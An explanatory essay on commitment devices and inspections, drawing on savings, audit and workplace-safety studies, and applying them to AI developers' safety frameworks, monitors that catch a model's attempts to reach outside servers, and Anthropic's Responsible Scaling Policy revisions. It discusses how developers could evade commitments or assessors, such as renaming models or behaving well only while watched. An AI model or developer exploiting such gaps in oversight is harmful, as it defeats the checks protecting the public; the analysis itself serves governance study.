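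This kind of promise needs a different remedy from present bias. A team that only needs to overcome its own impatience can use a private penalty. The government in the flood plain example needs a commitment that people who might build houses there know about and believe, because it wants to change what they do before the flood. Likewise, the AI developer in the hospital example needs the hospitals to believe by May, and preferably by January, that it will hold the model back.

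### What a device needs

Strotz writes that people can precommit either by making the later choice irrevocable or by arranging a penalty for their future selves. His examples include savings clubs with poor interest rates, joining the army, and his own choice to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the money. Bryan and colleagues add cutting up credit cards and renting a motel room for the day to get writing done. They credit many of their examples to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied both how people bind themselves and how they use commitments to influence opponents.

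A commitment device with a penalty needs an observable trigger, someone to verify whether it has occurred, a loss that the person cares about, and no easy way to avoid that loss. "We will delay if the model seems unsafe" has a poor trigger because the team itself decides what seems unsafe. "We will delay if the model reaches an outside server in any of 200 attempts" has a much better trigger, but someone outside the team still has to run or check the attempts, and the company has to lose something if it ships regardless.

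A commitment device can have a loophole that is easy to overlook. In a Philippine savings scheme, some customers locked their savings away until they had reached a chosen amount. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, point out that a customer could have borrowed the missing amount from a friend for five minutes, shown it to the bank and withdrawn everything. They found no sign that anyone did. An AI company could get around a promise about a model in similar ways, such as by renaming the model so that the promise no longer covers it.

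Bryan and colleagues distinguish hard commitment devices from soft ones by the penalty for breaking the commitment. A savings account that pays no interest if the customer misses a monthly deposit is hard, while a separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation" is soft. The hardest devices make breaking the commitment impossible. For the AI team, a soft device might be a note on the office wall with the planned release date, and a hard one might be a release system that needs two keys, one of them held by the outside assessor.

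Economic theory does not easily explain why soft devices would work, since someone willing to break a plan should also be willing to ignore a label. But Bryan and colleagues think soft devices are more common in practice than hard ones. Soft devices are also easier to undo if they turn out to be a mistake. If the team finds in April that the monitor is pointless, it can take down the note, whereas with the hard device it would have to persuade the assessor to use her key.

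American courts limit how firmly a contract can bind a company to a promise. Laibson's *Golden Eggs* paper explains that courts let contracts set damages that reflect the other side's likely losses, but generally won't enforce a sum meant to punish a breach. Suppose an AI company agrees to pay a foundation $10 million if it skips a safety test. The foundation loses nothing if that happens, so it might not be able to collect. A promise to refund customers who receive a less secure product is more likely to be enforceable, because those customers have lost something. The two sides can also renegotiate a contract, and a partner that depends on the company's business may well agree to do so.

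### Savings accounts and cigarettes

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested the Philippine scheme with a random control group. They worked with a rural bank on Mindanao and surveyed 1,777 of its current and former clients. They offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that locked their money until a date or an amount that the client picked. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was its only attraction. Of the people offered the account, 202 (28.4%) opened one. The bank's marketers visited another randomly chosen group and encouraged its members to save, but didn't offer them the new account.

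After a year, average savings had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among people assigned to the locked account than in the control group, which got neither the account nor a visit. That was about 81% of what people had saved before. But the estimate is imprecise and meets only the loosest of the usual standards for statistical significance. Ashraf and colleagues also couldn't statistically distinguish the average gain from that of people who got only a visit encouraging them to save. The evidence is stronger that the account increased the number of people who saved more. Those assigned to it were 10.2 percentage points more likely to increase their balance than the control group, and 5.6 points more likely than people who got only the visit.

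Half of the commitment savings accounts never grew beyond the opening deposit of 100 pesos. The accounts restricted withdrawals but didn't require further deposits. A promise not to release a model without a monitor has the same weakness, since the company can keep the promise without ever building a good monitor.

Ashraf and colleagues also found some evidence that the device reached people who needed it. Before offering the account, they asked clients to choose between smaller sums soon and larger sums later. Women who were impatient about the present but patient about the future were 15.8 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account. For men, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance. Some clients may have wanted to protect the money from relatives rather than from their own spending.

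Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2009) tested a stricter commitment device on smokers, and Laibson summarises the results in his lecture. Smokers were offered an account in which they could deposit money for six months before taking a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. They got the money back if they passed and lost it if they failed. Only 11% of those offered the account accepted. The quit rate among everyone offered it, including those who refused, was 3 percentage points higher than in the control group, and the effect persisted in surprise tests at twelve months.

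The three-point effect is an average over everyone who was offered the account, so the effect on the people who signed up was much larger. If the offer did nothing for the 89% who refused, it led about 27% of those who accepted to quit (3 divided by 11). The account had three features that the AI team's March plan lacks: a test can detect nicotine whatever the smoker says, somebody else runs the test, and the smoker's money is already in the account when the result comes in.

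### Why few people bind themselves

Most people turn these devices down even when they are free. Laibson also reports a trial in which workers could choose a contract that halved their pay per item if they missed a target and never paid them more than the ordinary contract. They chose it 35% of the time. In the experiment with tedious work, however, 48 of 80 people were willing to commit, though most of them wouldn't pay to do so.

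Many people don't expect to need help keeping their plans. Economists call them naive, and they call people who know they won't keep their plans sophisticated. Naive people see no reason to limit their later choices. People also seem to be more naive about themselves than about others. Laibson describes work by Fedyk (2017), who asked students when they and their classmates would hand in an assignment. The students underestimated how late they would be themselves but predicted their classmates' lateness much more accurately. An AI team that wants to know whether it will really take the six weeks might do well to ask another team.

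Partly naive people can end up worse off with a commitment device than without one. Suppose the team knows it is impatient but thinks its β will be 0.6 when it is really 0.5. It expects the monitor's benefit to be worth 7.2 on the Friday, against a cost of 8, so it sets an immediate penalty of 1, more than enough to cover the gap of 0.8. On the Friday the benefit is worth only 6, so the team ships without the monitor and incurs the penalty.

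People who set their own penalty may therefore choose one too small to keep them saving, and then lose it. *When Commitment Fails* examines another Philippine savings account, which required fixed regular instalments and let clients choose their own penalty for default. Offering the account greatly increased average bank savings, but an average can rise even when some clients default and lose their penalty. J-PAL (2021), a research network that runs randomised trials on poverty, reviewed twelve evaluations covering 21 commitment savings products and found no design that suits everyone.

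Some people understand their weaknesses and still refuse commitment devices, for good reasons. Strotz thought uncertainty was the main reason precommitment isn't more common, because people will give something up to keep their options open when they don't know what they will want or be able to do. Ericson and Laibson add that people can put the present first without wanting to commit themselves.

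Strotz also offers an alternative to binding oneself, which is to choose only plans that one will follow. Suppose the full monitor costs 8 and brings 12. The team will abandon it, because on the day it values the benefit at only half, or 6. If a simpler monitor costs 2 and brings 5, the team will value the benefit at 2.5 and build it without the threat of a penalty. That is worse than building the full monitor but better than planning the full monitor and shipping without one.

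Many of the commitments people accept come with something else they want. Laibson mentions jobs with deadlines and mortgages with compulsory monthly payments. Employers and banks rarely advertise these restrictions as a benefit. A developer that would never volunteer for an outside test might accept one to get a large contract with a hospital that requires it. If the work has a deadline and the contract is valuable enough, the developer's staff can accept the test without admitting that they need the discipline.

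### Choosing the test before seeing the result

Scientists face a similar temptation after collecting their data. Suppose a trial measures ten separate health outcomes, and the drug does nothing. If each outcome has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A researcher who can pick the main outcome afterwards will often be able to report a success, and may believe that the chosen outcome was the important one all along.

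Trial registration commits researchers to a main outcome before the trial begins. They record it in a public, dated register, so readers can check whether the published paper reports the same outcome. Researchers can still switch outcomes if no editor or reviewer looks at the register.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, compared large American heart trials from before and after 2000, around when registration became standard for them. The share that found a benefit on the main outcome fell from 57% to 8%. A drop would be expected if researchers had previously been choosing their main outcomes late. But ordinary heart treatment also improved, which left new treatments less room to do better, and researchers may already have found the treatments with the largest effects. The comparison also covers only a few dozen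 trials and has no control group that went without registration, so it can't show how much of the drop registration caused.

Registered reports go further by also binding the journal. Reviewers judge the question and the method before the researchers have any results, and the journal agrees to publish whatever they find if they follow the plan. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary papers. Almost all of the ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, but fewer than half of the registered reports did. Researchers chose their own format, so some of the difference could come from people using registered reports for ideas they already doubted.

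A developer can use the same method before testing a model. It would write down the tasks, the number of runs and the score that would stop the release, and leave a dated copy with an assessor. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of scoring below the limit on any one run of a noisy test. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, the chance of a reassuring result rises to 67%. The developer can't do this without breaking its own plan if it has fixed the number of runs in advance. The arrangement would be closer to a registered report if the developer also agreed beforehand that the assessor would publish the result either way.

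Somebody still has to enforce the plan. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year of completion and allows fines for those who don't. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that fewer than half of the trials due to report results had done so on time. The deadline was clear and anyone could look up who had missed it, but regulators had not been issuing the fines, so a sponsor that noticed this had little reason to hurry.

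### When to leave a way out

A rigid promise can oblige people to do something foolish, because a later change of mind isn't always weakness. Bryan and colleagues illustrate this with a runner who signed a $1,000 contract before setting out. Ten minutes into the run, she may know much more about how painful it is than she did when she signed, and if she has twisted her ankle, walking is the right choice.

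An escape clause is a stated condition under which a commitment no longer applies. Suppose that in nine cases out of ten the six-week delay costs 8 and brings 12, as before. In the tenth, the new model fixes a serious security flaw in the old one, so delaying it costs 30. Judged from March, without the factor of β that shrinks every cost and benefit equally, a rigid promise to delay is worth

0.9 × (12 − 8) + 0.1 × (12 − 30) = 1.8

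With no promise, the team always ships on Friday and gets 0. A promise with an exception for security emergencies is worth 0.9 × 4, or 3.6, if the team uses the exception honestly. If the team also invents an emergency in half of the ordinary cases, the value drops to 1.8, the same as under the rigid rule. The exception is therefore better than the rigid rule as long as the team abuses it in less than half of the ordinary cases. If emergencies were rarer or less serious, that threshold would be lower.

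A penalty for using the exit clause can prevent most of the abuse. On an ordinary Friday, the impatient team gains 2 by shipping. In an emergency it gains 24, because it avoids a loss of 30 and gives up a benefit that it values at 6. Any immediate penalty between 2 and 24 will therefore deter casual use of the clause and still let the team respond to an emergency. If the penalty is 5, the promise is worth 3.6 − 0.1 × 5, or 3.1, still well above the value of the rigid rule.

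*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) applies this idea to central banks. In its model, the government appoints a central banker who cares more about inflation than it does, but keeps the power to overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. In ordinary times, overruling isn't worth the penalty. The banker knows that it would be after an extreme shock, and so gives way enough in those cases to avoid being overruled. The government gets most of the discipline of a strict rule without having to follow the rule when doing so would be disastrous.

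In these models, a requirement for evidence can deter exit just as a fee can. The Philippine bank let clients withdraw early if they brought a hospital bill for a medical emergency, a death certificate for a death in the family, or papers from a local official for a move out of the area. Nobody used these exits in the first six months. Claiming to be ill is easier than producing a hospital bill. An AI developer's exit clause could similarly require a signed statement from an outside security firm that the old model's flaw is real, whereas a clause that applies whenever the company "judges that circumstances have changed" requires no evidence.

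### When a rival hasn't promised anything

The argument so far assumes that waiting is worth it to the team and that the main danger is its own later impatience, but a competitor can change that. Suppose a rival is about to release a similar model without a monitor. Customers may leave during the six weeks, so the delay's harm to the company rises from 8 to 11. The monitor may also do less good, because the public will be exposed to the rival's model anyway, so the benefit falls from 12 to 9. The delay is now a bad plan for the company even in March, so a team that drops it isn't being weak-willed.

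A large enough penalty would still force the company to wait. That might be good for the public, since the company's figures leave out much of the harm to other people, and one unmonitored model may be less dangerous than two. But the company has little reason to accept such a penalty voluntarily. This problem affects Anthropic's commitment to pause and any other promise a developer makes alone in a competitive market.

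The company could promise to delay unless a rival releases a comparable model first. This keeps it from releasing out of impatience when no rival is close, but still lets it respond to one that is. In a crowded market, though, a rival is nearly always about to release a model. If there is a 90% chance of a comparable release in any six-week period, the promise will bind the company about one time in ten. The company will also be tempted to decide for itself what counts as comparable, so an outsider should decide.

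A clause that lets the company ship as soon as its rival does also affects the rival. If the rival knows that the company will wait six weeks regardless, it can ship first and have the customers to itself for that time. If it knows that the company will respond by shipping immediately, it gains less by hurrying. Two companies that each promise to wait as long as the other does could both be better off than if they raced, provided that both prefer waiting together and someone can verify that neither has shipped in secret. If either expects the other to cheat, it may decide to ship first.

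The promise works only if the rival knows about it. Bryan and colleagues mention the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which will destroy everything if anyone launches a nuclear attack on Russia. The machine would deter an attack if other countries knew about it, but the Russians haven't told anyone yet.

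## What organisations do when they expect an inspection

Staff may work more carefully before an inspection because they expect it, and they may work differently afterwards because of what the inspector found or because they now believe she might come back. If most of the benefit comes from expecting a check, an inspector who can visit only a few places should make sure that everyone thinks she might come. But if most of it comes from the visit itself, this will do little for the places she never visits.

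Comparing inspected organisations with uninspected ones won't reliably reveal either effect. Safety inspectors often go where there has been an accident or a complaint, so the firms they visit can look worse than others even if the visits help. An accident may also be bad luck, in which case the firm's record will probably improve the next year whatever the inspector does. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), which concerns America's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), warns that statistical adjustments for such differences can still give highly inaccurate results. Researchers get better answers when organisations are chosen for inspection at random, or nearly so.

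### Telling villages that the auditors will come

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment with 608 villages across Java that, in September 2003, were about to surface their dirt roads with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village had a government grant of about $8,800, more than its ordinary annual budget, and elected a team to buy the materials and hire the workers. Some of the money usually went missing. Each village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In 283 villages, which Olken chose by lottery, officials learned before construction began that auditors would definitely come and would present their findings at a public meeting.

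Olken estimated how much was missing without relying on the auditors. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to measure the materials, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. He compared the resulting cost estimate with what the village said it had spent. Some sand blows off the trucks even when nobody steals, so his team also built four short test roads to measure ordinary losses.

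Missing spending on the roads averaged 27.7% in villages that were not told an audit was certain and 19.2% in villages that were, which is nearly a third lower. The difference for the roads alone falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and it shrinks to 4.8 percentage points in one version of the analysis. When Olken included the culverts and walls that villages built alongside the roads, the difference was about nine points in every version and was statistically significant.

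Most of the audits' effect seems to have come from the threat of being audited. In each subdistrict facing audits, one village had its first audit during construction, and the others had theirs only after engineers had measured their roads. Olken found no significant difference between the two groups in how much the audits helped.

Raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% multiplies *p* by 25 in the rule for when a developer takes a precaution, but about a fifth of the money still disappeared. The auditors had trouble proving theft. They found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but it was usually a procedural fault, such as a badly kept ledger of daily spending (half of the villages) or insufficient receipts (17%). Such findings can embarrass an official but are not enough to convict him. So although *p* was 1, *q*, the chance that an auditor who looks can establish the lapse,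 was still low. Village heads who faced an election within two years had more to lose, and Olken estimates that only about 6% of spending was missing in their audited villages.

The auditors examined the accounts and the road, but not who got the jobs. Relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the project in audited villages than in other villages, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. Those are big differences, since only 30% of households had such work. Officials who could no longer take as much cash may have given their families jobs instead, or they may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. Olken leans towards the first explanation, partly because the audits had no clear effect on the hiring of other well-connected villagers, but he doesn't consider the matter settled.

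An AI team could respond in much the same way. If it knows the assessor will examine only the monitor, it may move engineers from other safeguards to work on it. The monitor would improve and the assessor's report would be accurate, but the model might be no safer.

### A smaller rise in risk

Few regulators can afford to check everybody. In *Audit risk and rent extraction*, Zamboni and Litschig (2018) studied what happened in Brazil when a lottery temporarily raised some municipalities' annual chance of an audit by about 20 percentage points. The share of audited money involved in corrupt purchasing fell by about 10 percentage points, and the proportion of purchases with evidence of corruption fell by about 15.

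That looks like a better return than Olken got from a far bigger increase in audit risk. It fits his guess that the first part of an increase may have most of the effect, so that a 25% or 50% chance of an audit in Java might have achieved most of what certainty did at a fraction of the cost. But Olken's engineers estimated what was missing from the road, while the Brazilian figures depend on what auditors found, so those figures could improve because officials who expected an audit stole less or because they just kept tidier files.

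The higher risk changed one part of a municipality's work, but it had no detectable effect on the quality of primary health care, which the researchers measured by surveying users, or on whether cash benefits went to eligible people. Perhaps this is because mayors have less control over how a nurse treats a patient than over who wins a contract.

Some mayors also avoided activity that auditors would examine. *Estimating the nature of political corruption* (Ramos, 2018) found that Brazilian mayors who faced a higher chance of an audit requested less money for infrastructure. The public lost little if the missing projects would mainly have rewarded campaign donors, but a town may have gone without a useful bridge. An AI developer could similarly respond to strict checks on public releases by releasing less and using more of its models internally. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on what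 the models do inside the company and whether anyone checks them there.

### A press release about the neighbours

A regulator can also change what firms expect without inspecting more of them. In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications when an inspection led to a large fine, usually at least $40,000. It didn't announce the policy. Johnson (2014) points out in *Public Safety Announcements* that employers probably found out only when they saw a press release about themselves or another employer.

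Which side of the cutoff a fine falls on is close to random. A factory fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but it's more likely to end up in the newspaper. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared what inspectors later found at neighbouring facilities in the same industry when the original fine was just above the cutoff with what they found when it was just below.

OSHA didn't strictly follow its rule of issuing press releases for fines above a cutoff, so a fine just above it raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Later inspections within five kilometres of the fined facility found 0.40 fewer violations on average if the fine was just above the cutoff rather than just below it. If the press releases caused all of that difference, each one prevented about 0.40 ÷ 0.24, or roughly 1.7, violations per inspection. That is a 73% reduction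 from the average of 2.3 violations found in inspections near facilities with fines just below the cutoff.

The 73% figure is less precise than it sounds. The margin of error in Johnson's appendix runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, and 2.9 is more than the average facility had to begin with. The estimated effect was smaller over longer distances, but it was still 0.66 fewer violations when he included all facilities within 50 kilometres. The effect was still visible in the third year after the fine.

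Johnson could see violations only at facilities that OSHA inspected, and the press releases could have changed which facilities those were. If a press release leads the most dangerous factories to make repairs, they have fewer accidents, so fewer of them are inspected after an accident. Johnson therefore also looked separately at inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. Fines fell by a similar proportion in those inspections, though the estimate was less certain.

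At neighbouring facilities, violations of the rules that the fined facility had broken fell by 0.22 per inspection, and violations of all other rules fell by the same amount. So the neighbours don't seem to have simply used the press release as a list of things to fix, which is encouraging for anyone worried that firms repair only what they expect an inspector to check. Perhaps a manager who reads about a neighbour's fine can't tell what an inspector would look for in his own factory, whereas the officials in Java knew what the auditors would cover.

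Other research has found that a typical OSHA inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at later inspections of the same facility. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) compares this with Johnson's 73% reduction and concludes that publicity about a neighbouring facility improves compliance more than an inspection of the facility itself. Given the margin of error, the two effects could well be similar. But a single press release reaches many firms, and Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release.

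The estimated effect of publicity was about 1.8 fewer violations in areas where unions were strong and almost exactly zero where they were weak. Johnson thinks bad publicity gives workers something to bargain with, which is useful only if they can bargain. Companies may have worried less about fines than about publicity. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy repeats a former OSHA director's remark that company lawyers said their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

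### While the inspectors are in the building

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them every 18 to 36 months, but the hospitals don't know which week it will come. A hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation. Miller's *Under Scrutiny* describes a study of 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 by Michael Barnett, Anupam Jena and their colleagues at Harvard. They compared Medicare patients who arrived during an inspection week with those who arrived in the three weeks before or after.

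Patients admitted during inspections were slightly less likely to die within 30 days than those admitted in ordinary weeks (7.03% compared with 7.21%). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 830 admissions. The true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly twice as large. At major teaching hospitals, the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93% during inspections.

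Staff knew in all seven weeks that an inspection could come at some point. Any benefit from that general expectation would also be present in ordinary weeks, so the comparison can't detect it. It shows only what changed while the inspectors were there, and the improvement disappeared soon after they left.

Oddly, the things that inspectors concentrate on hardly changed. Patients caught about as many infections in hospital during inspection weeks as in other weeks. The researchers suspect that doctors and nurses were more attentive to everything. If so, an inspector who judges a hospital by what she sees that week will think it's safer than it usually is. Engineers might likewise read every alert from their monitor while an assessor sits beside them, then go back to skimming the alerts after the assessor leaves. An embedded evaluator who stays for months will probably see more of their ordinary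 habits, because few people can stay on their best behaviour for that long.

Accreditation may have slower benefits that a comparison of neighbouring weeks would miss. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* reviews 24 studies of patients' outcomes. Fifteen found positive effects and five found none. However, several of these studies compare hospitals with high and low compliance, and good management may explain both better compliance and better outcomes.

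### After the inspectors have left

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's safety agency had selected at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. Managers in both groups had equal reason to expect an inspection before the draw, so the comparison can isolate the effect of the visit itself.

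Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms later had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the uninspected firms, with no discernible harm to sales, jobs or survival. Both groups had faced the same odds of being inspected, so the difference is an effect of the inspection itself. The effect might come from fixing hazards that the inspector pointed out, or from managers' fear that she would return.

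The result from a much larger federal programme was weaker. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, report that each randomly allocated OSHA inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, also a 9% reduction. But the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, focuses its review, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, on the analysis the researchers committed to in advance. In that analysis, which covered 13,251 workplaces, being selected for inspection reduced injuries by 3% over about four years. For the workplaces that inspectors reached, the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries each. Neither estimate quite met the usual standard for statistical significance.

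Both figures can be right. The lower one doesn't adjust for the 24% of unselected workplaces that were inspected within the next three years anyway, which makes the two groups look more alike. But the researchers had fixed that calculation beforehand, so it's safer to rely on. Both figures are averages, and the effect varies a lot between workplaces. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where an inspection would help most.

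Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption* that audits in Brazil reduced later corruption and made legal action more likely. They explain that if a mayor knew the exact risk of an audit, he would already have taken it into account, and a past audit could reduce later corruption only by changing who holds office. But mayors don't know the risk exactly, so an audit can persuade them that it's higher than they had thought, or that the consequences are worse.

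So the experience of being inspected affects organisations partly by changing what they expect from later inspections. A weak inspection could therefore do harm. If an AI team worries about its assessor for a year, and she then spends an afternoon just checking that the forms are complete, the team will prepare less for the next inspection than if she had never come.

### Who pays the inspector

Even yearly inspections can be ineffective if the inspected firm controls the inspector's income. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. An auditor who reported that a factory had exceeded the legal limit could expect the factory to hire someone else the next year. Many of the auditors' reports falsely put pollution just under the limit.

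In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested another arrangement in a randomly selected group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, so a factory could no longer choose a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the factories, and later in the experiment the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

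An auditor under the old system gained nothing by reporting honestly and could lose a client for it. Under the new system, a flattering report brought no extra work, and a second measurement might expose it. The auditors began reporting pollution much more truthfully. The factories then cut their pollution even though nobody had tightened the limits, presumably because the regulator could now find out which factories were breaking the law. But the researchers changed the assignment, the source of the fee and the repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. An evaluator whom an AI company selects and pays may feel the same pressure as the auditors did under the old system.

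Olken saw something similar when villagers acted as the judges. People in some villages received anonymous forms for commenting on the road project. Missing spending fell by 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the analysis, when schoolchildren took the forms home, but it didn't fall at all when neighbourhood heads handed them out. Comments on the forms the heads distributed were more favourable, which suggests that the heads gave them to people who liked the project.

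Judges also tend to protect their own interests. Olken gave other villages hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials explained their spending. Attendance rose by about 40%, and missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, but missing materials didn't fall. Workers at the meetings could claim their own pay, whereas missing gravel harmed everybody a little, so nobody had much reason to complain about it. Customers who test an AI product may likewise catch the faults that cost them money and ignore dangers to other people.

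### Which features made a difference

| Setting | Chance of a check | Warning | Publicity | Who pays the inspector | What offenders risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads in Java | Raised from 4% to 100% | Months ahead | Auditors present findings to the village | Government | Shame, repayment, lost votes, rarely prosecution |
| Brazilian municipalities | Raised by about 20 points | Higher risk, no certain visit | Findings expose officials | Government | Lost votes, legal action |
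| Neighbours of fined American firms | Unchanged | Press policy not announced | Local news of large fines | Government | Fines, bad publicity, workers' demands |
| American hospitals | Every 18 to 36 months | None | Not tested | Accrediting body | Loss of accreditation |
| Californian workplaces | Decided by lottery | Not tested | Not tested | Government | Fines |
| Factories in Gujarat | Regular | Routine audits, random repeat checks | Not tested | At first the factory, then a central fund | Action by the regulator |

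These settings differ in so many ways that comparing rows proves little. The strongest evidence about a feature comes from studies that changed it. Olken's study and Zamboni and Litschig's both raised the chance of a check, and corruption fell in each. OSHA's cutoff changed only the publicity. The Gujarat experiment changed who paid the auditors, along with other things.

The evidence on sanctions is weaker. Village heads with an election coming up responded more to audits, and firms responded more to publicity where unions were strong, but elections and unions were not randomly assigned. None of the studies compared announced inspections with surprise ones. Warning gives people time to make real improvements. A village that learned of its audit only after finishing its road, for example, couldn't have put more gravel in it. Warning also gives people time to shift the benefits to places the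 auditors won't check.

A regulator with little money might tell all AI developers that they face a real chance of a check, select the models by lottery and publish the serious findings. It could name some of the subjects it will examine and keep others secret. This would be cheaper than inspecting every release thoroughly, and the expectation of being checked is what changed behaviour in Java and Brazil. The regulator would still have to carry out enough thorough checks for developers to take the lottery seriously.

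### Fewer companies and rarer disasters

These results from villages and factories are hard to apply to AI developers. The OSHA trial covered thousands of workplaces where injuries occurred regularly, and researchers still struggled to detect a 3% reduction. Suppose that one AI release in a hundred leads to a serious accident and that inspections would halve the risk. A researcher would need about 4,700 releases with inspections and another 4,700 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. AI companies release far too few major models for that.

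Johnson dealt with a similar problem by counting violations as well as injuries. That requires an agreed list of violations, which OSHA's inspectors have. AI assessors have far fewer agreed standards, and some may check paperwork instead, because it is easy to agree on whether a form is missing. Even in Java, where the auditors knew what a road should contain, most of their findings were about procedure.

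It's also hard to measure the truth independently of the inspection. Olken could dig up a road, but nobody can measure a company's safety that directly. An assessor could instead plant known faults, much as Olken built test roads. For example, she might have a model make 50 attempts to reach an outside server and count how many the monitor catches. She would learn something about the monitor, but little about kinds of attack she hadn't thought to plant.

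There are so few leading AI companies that they all follow one another's news. Olken worried that officials would hear about audits in nearby villages, so he randomised audits by subdistrict. An experiment on AI companies would have no control group that wouldn't hear about the audits. However, following one another's news could also make publicity more powerful. A press release from OSHA had its largest effect within five kilometres, but lawyers at every AI company can read California's complaint against OpenAI.

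Whether a company does anything about an expected inspection may depend on who can put pressure on it. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised violations there. A hospital chain could similarly drop an AI model after reading a bad assessment, if it has another to switch to.

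## Safety frameworks as promises about later decisions

AI assessors have few agreed standards to apply, so developers have written their own in safety frameworks. Outsiders can later compare a release with what the developer promised. Developers first published these frameworks voluntarily. Laws in the European Union and California now rely on them, but Anthropic (2026) still calls its policy voluntary.

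### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which the developer promises not to continue without a certain safeguard if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Such a commitment needs a capability threshold that marks where the danger begins, a test for whether a model has crossed it, a required safeguard, and a consequence if the safeguard isn't ready.

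In March, the team with the monitor could write a framework promising that if the model reaches an outside server in more than 4 of 200 attempts, the team won't release it until the monitor stops at least 95% of such attempts. The test is the 200 attempts, the threshold is 4, the safeguard is the monitor, and the consequence is missing the Friday release. An engineer who thinks the model will never reach a server can agree to this as easily as one who thinks it will, because the team only has to act on the promise if the model exceeds the threshold.

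Real commitments are less exact. Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more capable models. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would fully assess a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better methods) or after six months' worth of further tuning. It would pause training if the model was at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security wasn't in place. Anyone with the records could check the fourfold increase, but deciding whether one model is at least as capable as another takes judgment.

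The developer usually makes that judgment itself. It typically sets the threshold, runs the test, builds the safeguard and decides whether the consequence applies, whereas the smokers who staked money on quitting had to pass a urine test that someone else ran.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its safety policy in September 2023, before any other company had one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares the wording of successive versions, in which the promise to pause changed a great deal.

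| Version | In force from | What Anthropic promised if safeguards weren't ready |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pause scaling, delay deployment, or both |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Act promptly to reduce the risk, if necessary with quicker interim measures |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Pause the training of models as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Delay, but only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |

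The promise had therefore begun to soften sixteen months before version 3.0. The interim measures in version 2.0 had to give the same assurance as the full standard, so they might have protected the public just as well. But Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision, and readers would have had to compare the two versions to notice it.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. These include filters to stop people from using a model to help make chemical or biological weapons, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), written by the employee who led the later rewrite of the policy, explains that Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, though it had not shown that the risk was high. More than nine months later, after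 work that included a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence either way.

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do from what it promises to do alone. The company now publishes a roadmap of its safety goals, along with risk reports every three to six months. The policy requires outside review of those reports only once the company's models reach a very high level of capability, although Karnofsky writes that Anthropic was already arranging a review.

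Anthropic has kept revising the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April. Zhu traced the 61 commitments involved in the change to that version and found that four were weaker and one was new. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and has the same main sections as version 3.0.

### What the policy changed inside the company

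Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and the following month began pushing for the rewrite of its policy. He has an interest in showing that the old policy achieved something, because he helped invent the idea, and that it had serious flaws, because he was defending its replacement. But he writes in a personal capacity, and some of what he admits is uncomfortable for both him and Anthropic.

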